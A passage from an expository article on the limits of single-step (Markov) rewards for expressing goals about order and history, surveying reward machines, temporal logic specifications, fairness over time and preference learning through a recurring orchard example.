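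This matters for another task Abel and colleagues mention, "always move in the same direction", in a grid where the state is the agent's position. Alice accepts four policies, one for each direction. The agent has a single start state, so if its moves are reliable, a policy that goes left in every cell it visits but would turn in cells it never visits has the same value as "always left". That alone makes the task inexpressible. If the start is away from the edge, a reward for every move that points straight away from the start would even pick out the right trajectories. If the agent could instead start in any cell, there would be a real failure to express a rule about sequences, because the state doesn't show which way the agent has been going. All four policies could then be optimal only if every direction were optimal in every cell, which would make a zigzag optimal too.

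### Testing a task by computer

Abel and colleagues also found a fast way to check whether a Markov reward can express a given task in a given environment. Their method uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with each state's reward weighted by how often the policy is expected to visit that state (with discounting). Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

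Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm looks for a reward that gives them all equal value. Any other policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state must be worse by at least some margin. The algorithm uses linear programming to find the largest possible margin. If it is positive, the algorithm returns a suitable reward. Otherwise, no such reward exists.

Looking only at these neighbouring policies greatly reduces the computation. An agent with 36 positions and four moves has about $5\times10^{21}$ deterministic policies, but each one has only 108 neighbours. The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. However, that size includes Alice's description of the task, and a trajectory ordering can be very long.

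They used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, a reward couldn't express some of the sets, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. So failures aren't limited to specially constructed cases. But people don't choose acceptable policies at random, so these results are little help in estimating how often failures affect tasks people want done.

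The results assume a finite environment, deterministic policies and a state description that Alice can't change. They don't cover how easy a reward is to learn from. Some tasks still can't be expressed even if Alice can choose the discount factor. And even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

### Trade-offs, risks and abilities

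A Markov reward is enough if Alice needs only one good policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that such a reward can express any task that consists of a single deterministic policy that picks its actions from the current state. The reward is 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. But whoever writes this reward must already know the policy, which leaves little for the agent to learn.

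Skalse and Abate add that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly. They therefore define a task as an ordering of all policies, a much stricter standard, and study three kinds of task under it.

*Multi-objective tasks* combine several rewards. Suppose a judge scores each policy by the lower of two averages, apples picked and pieces of garbage cleared. A policy that averages four apples and no garbage scores 0, as does one that averages no apples and four pieces of garbage. A policy that averages two of each scores 2, the best of the three. If an apple earns $w_1$ and a piece of garbage $w_2$, the undiscounted returns are $4w_1$, $4w_2$ and $2w_1+2w_2$. The balanced policy's return is exactly halfway between the other two, for the same reason that ga came out between gg and aa.

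Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a multi-objective task only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities, such as putting respect before apples. It also excludes goals with thresholds, such as "as many apples as possible, provided that average trespass stays below a limit".

In *risk-sensitive tasks*, a safe result can be better than a gamble with a higher average. Somebody might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra point is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that no other Markov reward can reproduce such a transformed total. If two reward functions rank all infinite trajectories in the same way, and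 the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, and a single-step reward doesn't include this information. The theorem covers all trajectories, including those that are impossible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where the agent can never return to an earlier state, the transformation is sometimes possible.

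*Modal tasks* concern what the agent could do, for example "always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and write an ordinary reward. Except in trivial cases, though, no single reward works in all environments. This is because the reward has no information about where the agent could still go, not because it omits the past.

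Only some of these failures involve history, and none of the three classes consists of rules about order. But they show that single-step rewards have many limits besides the one in the orchard example. Skalse and Abate also point out that most reward learning methods fit a single-step reward, so they can't exactly match the judgements of a person with a goal in one of these classes.

### Objectives with different discount rates

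*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* gives a case where history matters even though nobody has asked for a particular order. Each day, an agent either works or plays. Playing earns a reward of 0.5, and its discount factor is only 0.5 because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Working earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of the two discounted returns.

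| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice in the same state, so if it recalculates, it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

No single-step reward with one fixed discount factor can fix this. The state is the same every day, so the averaging argument from the orchard applies, and "play once, then work" can't score higher than both "always play" and "always work".

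The paper generalises this with a theorem that, under certain assumptions, no Markov reward can combine objectives with different discount factors. The theorem assumes that each objective and their combination satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. The agent's preferences today about tomorrow must match its preferences when tomorrow comes (dynamic consistency). If two options are equally good under every objective, they must be equally good under the combination. Each objective must also have some weight in the combination, and the method must work for any set of objectives.

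To see why, suppose two options score equally on the work objective. The combined objective then has to rank them by play alone, so it has to use play's discount factor. By the same reasoning, when two options score equally on play, it has to use work's discount factor. If the two factors are equal, these requirements don't conflict, and a Markov reward can combine the objectives.

The paper's solution is to remember one number per objective and adjust the weights as time passes. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working immediately is worth 2.70, so the agent works. With constant discount factors, these numbers depend only on how many days have passed, not on what the agent did, so a clock would be enough here, although it wasn't enough for garbage and apples with idle steps.

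Dynamic consistency is also open to dispute. The paper itself argues against relying on it for long-term plans, because people's preferences change and they shouldn't be bound forever by what an earlier generation wanted.

### When a single-step reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They begin with preferences between finite histories of observations and actions, without assuming any particular environment. These preferences also cover lotteries, such as an even chance of one history or another.

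Their first four axioms are the standard ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for rational choice:

- *Completeness:* any two lotteries are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
- *Transitivity:* preferences don't go round in circles.
- *Independence:* mixing the same third option into two lotteries, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity:* if one option lies between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

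Together, these axioms give every history $h$ a value $v(h)$, and the better lottery is the one with the higher expected value. This is already enough for a reward that can depend on the whole history, since each step can simply earn the change in value it causes. A Markov reward needs one more axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $x$ be a single step, with its observation and action, and let $x\cdot h$ be the history that starts with $x$ and continues with $h$. The five axioms hold if and only if there are rewards $r$ and discount factors $\gamma$ such that

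$$v(x\cdot h)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,v(h)$$

Under the last axiom, putting the same first step before two different histories may shrink the difference in value between them or leave it unchanged, but it can't create a difference or reverse one. The discount factor $\gamma(x)$ can be anything from 0 to 1 and may depend on the step.

A preference about order can break this axiom. Suppose a judge checks only whether the agent has picked up garbage (g) and then an apple (a). The one-step histories g and a both fail, so they tie. Adding a g to the front of each gives gg, which still fails, and ga, which passes. No discount factor can turn a tie into a difference in this way.

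However, the earlier proof about ga, ag and gg has a loophole, because the discount may vary from step to step. Suppose garbage earns 1 and an apple earns 2, with a discount factor of 1 after garbage and 0 after an apple. Then ga scores 3, while ag, gg and aa all score 2. The same method works for longer runs of a fixed length, even with idle steps. For twenty steps, suppose an apple earns 20 and a piece of garbage earns 1, idle steps have no reward and no discounting, and the discount factors after garbage and apples stay the same. Every run with some garbage before its first apple then scores at least 21, and every other run scores at most 20.

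The discount now substitutes for a memory, because nothing after the first apple counts and any garbage that earns points must have come before it. But this means that further apples and any amount of trespass after the first apple don't count either. Runs that the judge considers equally good also get different scores, because two pieces of garbage before the apple earn more than one. This is why the loophole doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the reward to reproduce the judge's ties as well.

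### Is it reasonable to ignore the past?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already studied a similar axiom, *memorylessness*. It requires that which of two continuations from the same state is better does not depend on how the agent reached that state. In their example of a preference that violates this axiom, an agent can reach a state by two routes and should then go one way if it took the first route and the other way if it took the second.

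Stronger assumptions lead to simpler scores. The examples on the right apply their distinctions to the orchard.

| Assumption about preferences | Form of the score | Example in the orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Each step adds a reward and multiplies the value of everything after it by a positive number | Each apple halves the value of everything after it |
| Additive | The score is a plain sum of rewards | One point off for every step outside the agent's own orchard |
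| Path-oblivious | Only the start and end states matter | The less garbage is left at the end, the better |

Bowling and colleagues show that, given the four standard axioms, their axiom is equivalent to additivity when every discount factor is 1. It is equivalent to memorylessness when the factors may take any positive value, even above 1. A factor of 0, like the one after an apple in the loophole, violates memorylessness because it turns every preference about what comes later into a tie.

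Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that if the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. This is plausible for someone who cares only about results, but it doesn't follow from the Markov property. A map of the orchard may be enough to predict the next effect of each action without showing who cleared the garbage. The judge may still care who cleared it, because what matters is a question of values.

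### What is left of the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues also responded to the counterexamples from 2021. They treat policies that produce the same histories as equally good, so the task about an unreachable state can't arise in their framework. The two-tree task violates temporal γ-indifference. If the agent clears at the first tree, Alice wants it to pick at the second, and if it picks at the first, she wants it to clear at the second. The action at the first tree therefore reverses her preference at the second, which no discount factor from 0 to 1 can do.

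They also point out that Abel and colleagues define both the preferences and the rewards on a state space fixed in advance. Its states contain enough information to predict what happens next, but may not contain enough to judge it. They cite later work by Abel and others (2022), in which a simple way of constructing a larger state removes the two-tree counterexample. Their own framework includes a version in which a designer computes the reward from observations that the agent may not have. If those observations include whether the agent has picked up any garbage, a single-step reward can express the rule about the first apple.

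There is less disagreement here than there may seem to be, and Abel and Dabney co-wrote both papers. Everyone accepts that a Markov reward can't express some preferences about the past when the state leaves out the relevant facts, and that adding those facts can solve the problem. The reward hypothesis is therefore false for the orchard rule if the reward has to use a given state that doesn't record past garbage. If the reward may use the whole history, the four standard axioms are enough to make the hypothesis true, but then it is very little help in designing a reward. In practice, the important question is how much of the past the state has to include.

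Bowling and colleagues don't claim that all human goals satisfy their axioms. They leave open whether a person who violates one is making a mistake or has a goal the theory doesn't cover. For example, a judge who cares about the order of garbage and apples isn't obviously irrational.

### Goals that no reward can express

Some goals cannot be expressed by any reward, even one that depends on the whole history. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) allow such rewards in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* and find that an agent can have a best policy even when no reward expresses its goal.

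One of their examples is a strict tie-breaking rule. In the orchard, the agent might have to keep the probability of trespass as low as possible and consider apples only when two policies are equally safe. If a designer tries to express this with a penalty of 1,000 for trespass and a reward of 1 for each apple, the agent will accept a one-in-2,000 chance of trespass to get another apple, because it loses half a point on average and gains one. A larger penalty makes the acceptable chance smaller but never reduces it to zero. The goal violates continuity, because an outcome can rank between two others without being exactly as good as any mixture of them.

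Their other example is an unacceptable risk. If a policy has any chance of causing a particular disaster, it is judged only by the probability of that disaster. Mixing the same small chance of disaster into two policies can therefore turn a clear preference into a tie, which violates independence.

A best policy still exists in both cases. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that one exists whenever preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy a weaker form of independence. This condition requires that if one option is at least as good as another, mixing the same third option into both does not make the first worse than the second, though it may produce a tie. The agent can then work backwards from the last step and choose the best action after each possible history. The proof assumes a fixed number of steps and finitely many observations and actions. Finding the best policy could take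 a lot of computation, because the number of histories grows so quickly with the number of steps.

"Inexpressible" here means that no reward for single steps can reproduce the full ranking of possible outcomes. A designer could still make the best policy optimal by rewarding the agent for following it, but would have to know that policy in advance. The rule about garbage and apples is much easier to express if the reward can depend on the history. A reward of one point for the first apple, given only if the agent has already picked up some garbage, separates every run that passes from every run that fails.

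## How can a rule about a sequence be turned into a reward?

A program must be able to compute a history-dependent reward step by step without storing every past step. If the designer knows the rule, a standard way to do this is to write the rule as a logical formula and convert it into a small automaton that follows the run event by event. The agent then receives the automaton's current state along with the state of the world. Working out an unknown rule from examples is a separate problem.

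### The rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is a formal language for statements about runs that come to an end. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, point out that this suits reinforcement learning, where training runs have a finite length. A formula starts from simple facts that are true or false at each step, such as g (the agent picks up garbage), a (it picks an apple) and own (it is in its own orchard). "Not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) have their usual meanings, and the temporal operators refer to later steps:

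| Operator | Name | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | there is a next step, and φ is true there |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that one |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for "¬F ¬φ". Many of the orchard criteria are short in this language. In the last row, h means that a neighbour clears garbage for the agent, and b means that the agent clears some for the neighbour.

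| Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent is always in its own orchard | G own |
| It spends at most one step outside | ¬F(¬own ∧ X F ¬own) |
| Some apple follows some garbage | F(g ∧ F a) |
| Some garbage comes before the first apple, and there is an apple in the end | (¬a U g) ∧ F a |
| The same, with exactly one piece of garbage before the first apple | (¬a ∧ ¬g) U (g ∧ X(¬g U a)) |
| After a neighbour's favour, the agent does one in return | G(h → F b) |

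The third, fourth and fifth rows are different readings of the instruction "garbage, then apples", and whoever writes the formula has to choose between them. The last formula may be more lenient than it looks, because an agent that receives ten favours from a neighbour can satisfy it by doing a single favour at the end of the run.

The fourth formula is the rule from the previous examples. Its first part, ¬a U g, requires the agent to pick up garbage at some point and to pick no apple before then. A run with garbage and no apples would satisfy this part, so the second part, F a, requires the agent to pick an apple at some point. The formula is correct only if g and a never happen at the same step, because a single step with both would satisfy it even though neither came first.

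### From the formula to a machine

To build the automaton, the designer asks after each event what the rest of the run still has to achieve. At the start, that is the whole formula. If the agent picks up garbage, the first part is settled and only F a remains. If it picks an apple first, nothing it does later can repair the run. Once it has picked up garbage and then an apple, nothing remains to be done. These four situations are the memory states, and the automaton moves between them as follows:

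| Memory state | After g | After a | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Garbage picked, reward 0 | Failure, reward 0 | Nothing yet, reward 0 |
| Garbage picked | Garbage picked, reward 0 | Success, reward 1 | Garbage picked, reward 0 |
| Success | Success, reward 0 | Success, reward 0 | Success, reward 0 |
| Failure | Failure, reward 0 | Failure, reward 0 | Failure, reward 0 |

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe automata of this kind, which they first proposed in 2018. A *reward machine* has a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting state. A labelling function $L$ takes each transition $(s,u,s')$, where $u$ is the action, and returns the set of events that occurred in it. From the memory state $m$ and these events, the machine then computes the next memory state and the reward:

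$$m'=\delta\big(m,L(s,u,s')\big),\qquad r=\rho\big(m,L(s,u,s')\big)$$

In the general version, each memory state has its own reward function for scoring single steps, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot uses.

Researchers studied rewards that depend on histories before reward machines were introduced. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) credit Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with first studying such rewards in 1996, and note that this early work already used finite-state machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues' contribution was to give the learning algorithm access to the machine, so that it can use the machine's structure to learn faster.

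The three runs that defeated the single-step reward now come out as the judge wants:

| Run | Memory states | Rewards | Return (no discounting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ga | Nothing yet → garbage picked → success | 0, 1 | 1 |
| ag | Nothing yet → failure → failure | 0, 0 | 0 |
| gg | Nothing yet → garbage picked → garbage picked | 0, 0 | 0 |

The machine also handles idle steps (n), which a clock could not. The good runs gan and nga both earn 1, while ggn and naa earn 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, gan is worth 0.9 and nga 0.81, so the agent gets more for finishing sooner, but every good run is still worth more than every bad one.

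### Pairing the memory with the world

The reward still depends on the past, but only through the memory state. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore treat the pair $\langle s,m\rangle$ as the state. The world behaves as before, and the memory state follows from the machine's rules:

$$p'\big(\langle s',m'\rangle\mid\langle s,m\rangle,u\big)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,u)&\text{if } m'=\delta\big(m,L(s,u,s')\big)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

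The reward is Markov with respect to these pairs. If two agents reach an apple with identical maps but only one has cleared any garbage, their memory states differ, so the same action can earn 1 for the agent that cleared garbage and 0 for the other. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from the pairs, and one that is guaranteed to find the best policy in ordinary problems will also find it here.

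The drawback is a larger set of states. The orchard has 36 positions for the agent, so four memory states make 144 pairs of position and memory state. If the run ends at success or failure, the agent acts in only the other two memory states, which leaves 72 pairs. Adding rules can multiply the number of memory states. "Always in own orchard" needs two (kept so far, broken), so tracking it together with the garbage rule takes up to eight. Ten separate rules with two memory states each could take 1,024.

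The agent must be able to see the memory state, or it will have the same problem as the coffee robot that couldn't tell whether an order was open. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, tested this in a grid where an agent had to visit the letters A, B, C and D in order. Agents that could see the memory state learned the task within 1,000 training runs. Agents trained with an earlier system, which computed rewards from the same rule but hid the memory state, failed to learn the task reliably. The earlier system also gave no rewards for intermediate stages, but that doesn't explain the failure, because agents that could see the memory state learned the task even without those rewards.

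### Learning faster with the machine

A reward machine lets an agent learn several things from one step. Suppose the agent picks an apple before any garbage. It fails and receives a reward of 0, but the algorithm can also calculate that the same step would have received 1 if the memory state had been "garbage picked". Learning from both versions teaches the agent how to reach an apple even on runs where it shouldn't have picked one. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM). Its basic form, which stores a value for each action in every pair of environment state and memory state, is guaranteed to find the best policy in the limit.

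They compared it with ordinary learning on the pairs and with a hierarchical method, which learns a separate skill for each move between memory states. The hierarchical method often learns quickly but can end up with an inferior policy, because it trains each skill only to finish its own stage as soon as possible. In the orchard, it might send the agent to the nearest piece of garbage even if a piece slightly farther away is right beside an apple.

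The first test used an office grid, with tasks such as delivering coffee without stepping on decorations. Over 60 trials, CRM quickly learned to perform all four tasks optimally, well ahead of ordinary learning. The gap was wider in a grid based on the game Minecraft, where the agent had to gather materials and use tools in a partly fixed order. CRM again found the best policies in a third setting, where the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in sequence.

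The last tests used a simulated running robot with six joints. One task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, CRM completed nine laps on average, while the hierarchical method completed about six because it ran at full speed into each turn. Ordinary learning was no better than random even after 30 million steps. But when the robot only had to run through a row of checkpoints to a distant goal, the hierarchical method did best. CRM was unreliable there because few of its imagined experiences earned a reward, so the robot learned little from them.

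These methods need fewer steps in the environment but more computation for each step. CRM took 49 minutes for the ten Minecraft tasks together, compared with 1.3 minutes for ordinary learning.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also used the machine to add intermediate rewards. They give each memory state a number $\Phi$, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$r'=r+\gamma\,\Phi(m')-\Phi(m)$$

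With a discount factor of 0.9, their method would give "nothing yet" a potential of −0.9, "garbage picked" −1, and success and failure 0. The run ga then earns 0 and 2, for a discounted return of 1.8, while ag earns 0.9 and 0. An agent that takes the apple first therefore gets an immediate reward even though it has failed. This is harmless in principle, because the extra rewards raise both returns by 0.9 and leave their order unchanged. In the experiments, the extra rewards helped ordinary learning and CRM in the grids but not in the tasks with continuous movement.

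### What finite memory cannot hold

A reward machine can express a rule if a finite number of memory states is enough to distinguish the histories that deserve different rewards. In computer science terms, the set of histories that earns each reward must be *regular*. The rule "at most three steps in a neighbour's orchard" qualifies because it needs only five memory states, one for each count from zero to three and one for "too many". A limit of $K$ steps needs $K+2$ states, so a limit of 1,000 steps is possible but clumsy.

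Other rules need a counter with no upper limit. Suppose the agent may spend no more steps in its neighbours' orchards than they have spent in its own. A machine with $k$ memory states can't enforce this for runs of every length. Consider $k+1$ runs that begin with 0 to $k$ steps of visits by neighbours. There are more runs than memory states, so the visits in two of the runs must leave the machine in the same state. Say these visits last $i$ steps in one run and $j$ in the other, with $i < j$. If the agent then trespasses for $j$ steps, it breaks the rule in the first run and keeps it in the second. The machine goes through the same memory states in both runs after the visits, so it can't reward the last step differently.

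A single-step reward of 1 for every step of a visit and −1 for every step of trespass adds up to the difference between the two durations, but it also penalises trespass that the rule allows. In practice, limiting the length of the run is more useful. If the run has 30 steps and at most one neighbour visits at a time, the difference lies between −30 and 30, so 61 memory states are enough to store it.

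### Fairness over time

Fairness is a common reason for caring about the history. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of delivering 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries in four monthly shipments. One plan serves the first country for two months and then the second, while another divides every shipment equally. Each country receives 40,000 doses under either plan, but the second plan may seem fairer because neither country has to wait. COVAX, the international programme for distributing Covid vaccines, used past allocations as an input when it calculated new ones.

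Alamdari and colleagues use a *status function*, which takes the history so far and returns a number for each person affected, such as how many doses they have received. Another function turns these numbers into a fairness score. The paper's four forms of fairness differ in when the evaluation takes place. *Long-term fairness* is evaluated only at the end, *periodic fairness* at regular intervals, and *anytime fairness* at every step. *Bounded fairness* is evaluated whenever some condition on the history holds, for example after each dozen doughnuts.

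Suppose the agent in the orchard clears one piece of garbage per step, for either neighbour B or neighbour C. At each moment of evaluation, we measure the gap between the number of pieces cleared so far for B and for C. The score is minus the sum of these gaps. The gaps after each step are 1, 2, 1 and 0 for the run BBCC, and 1, 0, 1 and 0 for BCBC.

| Form | When to evaluate | BBCC | BCBC | What the memory must hold |
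|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | At the end | 0 | 0 | The difference so far |
| Periodic | Every two steps | −2 | 0 | The difference, and whether the step is odd or even |
| Anytime | At every step | −4 | −2 | The difference so far |
| Bounded | Whenever a neighbour receives a second piece | −2 | −1 | The difference, and each neighbour's count up to two |

For long-term fairness, the reward function must also depend on whether the run has ended. Alamdari and colleagues point out that for periodic fairness with period $p$, a counter that resets every $p$ steps is enough. A two-state machine can track whether the number of steps is odd or even, but LTLf has no formula for "this run has an even number of steps", so some machines express rules that LTLf can't.

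The difference between B and C is harder to store, because it can grow with the length of the run. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can make the status function depend only on the current state if and only if the function has finitely many possible values and, for each value, the set of histories that lead to it is regular. If these conditions hold, the designer can run an automaton for each value and store all their states together. Conversely, if a finite memory works, the pairs of world state and memory state already form the automata. An unlimited count of doughnuts therefore doesn't meet the conditions, though the counts can still be stored for runs of limited length.

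Making the status visible isn't always enough. If a run's score is its worst moment instead of a sum, the memory also has to hold the worst gap so far. A score for each moment can also leave out who was at a disadvantage. BCBC and BCCB both have gaps of 1, 0, 1 and 0, but B is ahead both times in the first run, while B and C take turns in the second. To capture this, Alamdari and colleagues suggest first adding up, for each person, how far they are above or below the average at every step. The totals for B and C are 1 and −1 in BCBC but 0 and 0 in BCCB.

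Their experiments used anytime fairness. In the first, a shop baked a doughnut at each of 100 steps and gave it to one of five customers, each of whom was at the counter 80 percent of the time. The reward added one to each customer's total and summed the logarithms of the results, so a doughnut counted for more if it went to somebody who had received few. The totals alone can combine in about 97 million ways, so the researchers used neural networks instead of a table. In the second, a bank lent money to members of two groups. It aimed for a profit of at least 10 percent and lost points for any difference in the number of loans between the groups.

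Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, uses counterfactual experiences, an idea from CRM. It calculates what the same decision would have earned if people had previously received different amounts. FairQCM had the highest fairness scores of the learning methods in both experiments. A recurrent network, which had to learn what to store, did better than some of the hand-designed memories.

In each experiment, FairQCM stored the same information as one of the methods it beat, so its advantage came from the extra experiences, not a better memory. It also used much more data in each update (2,048 experiences against 64 in the doughnut shop), so part of its lead may come from more computation. All the learning methods had some form of memory, so the experiments don't show how much fairness an agent loses without one.

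In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith apply the same forms to people with conflicting preferences. In their example, an AI assistant books restaurants for three friends, two of whom like one kind of food while the third likes a different kind. A series of bookings can suit everybody even though no single booking does. The researchers suggest counting, after every dozen visits, how often each friend has had the food they like. The score is the product of all these counts, so it is zero if the third friend has had no suitable meal by the first count. They add that people can have preferences about order, such as the main course before dessert, and that reward machines can describe some of these.

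### Graded, noisy and counting rewards

The orchard machine gives no reward until the agent succeeds, and an untrained agent may take a long time to succeed by chance. Adalat and Belardinelli therefore use a version of LTLf in which every formula has a value between 0 and 1. "Not" turns $x$ into $1-x$, and "and" takes the lower of two values. F takes the highest value over the steps and G takes the lowest, so the machine can store the highest or lowest value so far in a register and give a reward at every step.

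This allows "always" to be partly satisfied. Suppose "own" has the value 1 inside the agent's orchard, 0.5 one cell outside and 0 further away. An agent that has strayed by one cell gets 0.5 for G own, and one that has gone further gets 0. But the lowest value doesn't depend on how long the agent stayed outside, so one step and ten steps just outside the boundary both give 0.5. A judge who cares about duration still needs a sum or a counter.

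Adalat and Belardinelli tested the method in twelve standard environments, measuring how much of the task agents completed during training. Graded rewards beat the all-or-nothing version in eleven. They raised completion from 5 to 95 percent in a task where the agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, but most of the other gains were below ten percentage points. The environments' own reward functions did better than the graded ones in nine of the twelve. In small grids, distance to the goal was a poor guide because it ignored obstacles. In their detailed example, a cart has to balance a pole and stay at a goal position. Both requirements are conditions that should hold over time, and neither involves a sequence of different events. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the benefits of frequent rewards than about rules of order.

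Adalat and Belardinelli's definition pairs the world state with the machine's state but leaves out the register values, such as the lowest value so far, which depends on the past. An agent that has strayed from its own orchard and returned gets 0.5, while one that never strayed gets 1, even though the rest of the state may be the same. To make the reward Markov, the state would have to include the registers too.

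If several rules apply, the designer has to decide how to combine them. In Adalat and Belardinelli's approach, breaking a safety rule blocks all other rewards for the rest of the run. Under this rule, an agent in the orchard that trespasses before getting its first apple would earn nothing for the apple, while one that trespasses afterwards would keep its point unless the designer also sets a penalty.

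Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, instead use a weighted sum of the rewards from several machines, so one rule can be traded off against another. They also put part of the history into the events by letting an event be a formula about continuous measurements over a short period, such as whether the agent has stayed within one cell of a neighbour for the last five steps. The formula's *robustness* is the margin by which the agent has met or missed the condition. The reward machine then only has to track the main stages of the task. They chose this division because translating a long temporal formula into a machine usually produces a large automaton that is hard to interpret.

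Rewards can also be noisy. In an example by Corazza and colleagues, an agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and then reach a market where prices vary. Their *stochastic reward machine* assigns each move a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed number. If the designer knows the machine, the noise changes little, since two machines with the same average rewards have the same best policy. Noise is a bigger problem for a program that has to infer the machine from rewards, because the program may add memory states to account for random variation.

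To handle rules that require counting, Donnelly and colleagues replace the finite machine with a program in the Runtime Monitoring Language, which can store and compare numbers. One short specification can then require $N$ events of one kind followed by $N$ of another, for any $N$. In one of their tasks, the agent has to visit C if it has seen A fewer than $M$ times, and D otherwise. A reward machine needs about $M$ branches for this, but their specification is the same length for every $M$.

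A shorter specification doesn't reduce the number of situations the agent has to learn about. The stored number is part of the memory state, so the agent may face infinitely many situations, and the usual guarantee that learning finds the best policy no longer holds. Donnelly and colleagues kept the numbers small in their experiments. In one task, the agent learned to read a number from 1 to 10 and then visit a letter that many times, and it succeeded for every number. Rival machines with counters failed above 3, but only because the researchers had defined those machines' events only up to 3. Up to that limit, a rival that used counterfactual experiences learned faster.

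### When the machine misses an event

All these methods need a program that detects the events correctly. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume perfect detectors, which they acknowledge is unrealistic in many real problems. If a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear what the next memory state should be. Stochastic reward machines don't solve this, because they allow for noise in the rewards but not in the events.

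An error in the memory can affect the rest of the run, rather than just one step as with a single-step reward. Suppose the detector misses one garbage pickup in ten. An agent that picks up one piece and then an apple will end in failure in a tenth of its runs, even though it followed the rule. If the errors are independent, picking up a second piece before the apple lowers this to one in a hundred, so the agent may learn to collect extra garbage.

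False alarms, by contrast, reward waiting. If the detector wrongly reports a pickup at one step in a hundred, an agent that does nothing for 20 steps and then takes an apple has an 18 percent chance of success. After 100 idle steps, its chance is 63 percent. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent could wait until a false alarm was almost certain and never clear any garbage.

In a grid world, the program tracks exactly what the agent picked up, so g and a are easy to detect. "The neighbour did the agent a favour" is harder to detect, even with perfect sensors. A neighbour may clear garbage from the agent's orchard only because it was blocking the way to an apple, and the designer has to decide whether that counts as a favour.

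## Why are rules about sequences hard to learn from human comparisons?

A reward machine is useful when the designer knows the rule. In reward learning, only the judge knows it, and the program has to infer it from the judge's choices between pairs of runs. Rules about order are hard to learn this way because the usual model can't represent them, and a model that can must handle an enormous number of possible histories. Each choice provides little information, and many different rules fit the same choices.

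### A preference that looks like a coin toss

Suppose a judge who wants garbage cleared before apples compares ga with ag a thousand times and picks ga every time. An undiscounted single-step reward gives both runs the same return, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 50 percent chance of either choice. Programs usually fit a reward model by minimising its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. For this pair the loss is

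$$-\ln\tfrac{1}{2}=\ln 2\approx 0.693$$

on the first answer and still 0.693 on the thousandth. A model that could represent the preference could bring the loss close to zero. Even with a judge who slipped in 5 percent of the answers, it could reach an average of 0.20.

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explicitly assumes that utilities add up over steps, and represents each trajectory by the number of times each state-action pair occurs. If the state doesn't record past events, the sequences ga and ag both become "one g, one a", so their order is lost before learning starts.

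In such a model, a firm preference about order looks like noise. Researchers could notice the mistake by showing the same pair several times, because a judge choosing at random would almost never pick ga nineteen times out of twenty. If every pair appears only once, they see only a higher average loss than they hoped for, which careless judges would also produce.

### Credit for whatever comes with the order

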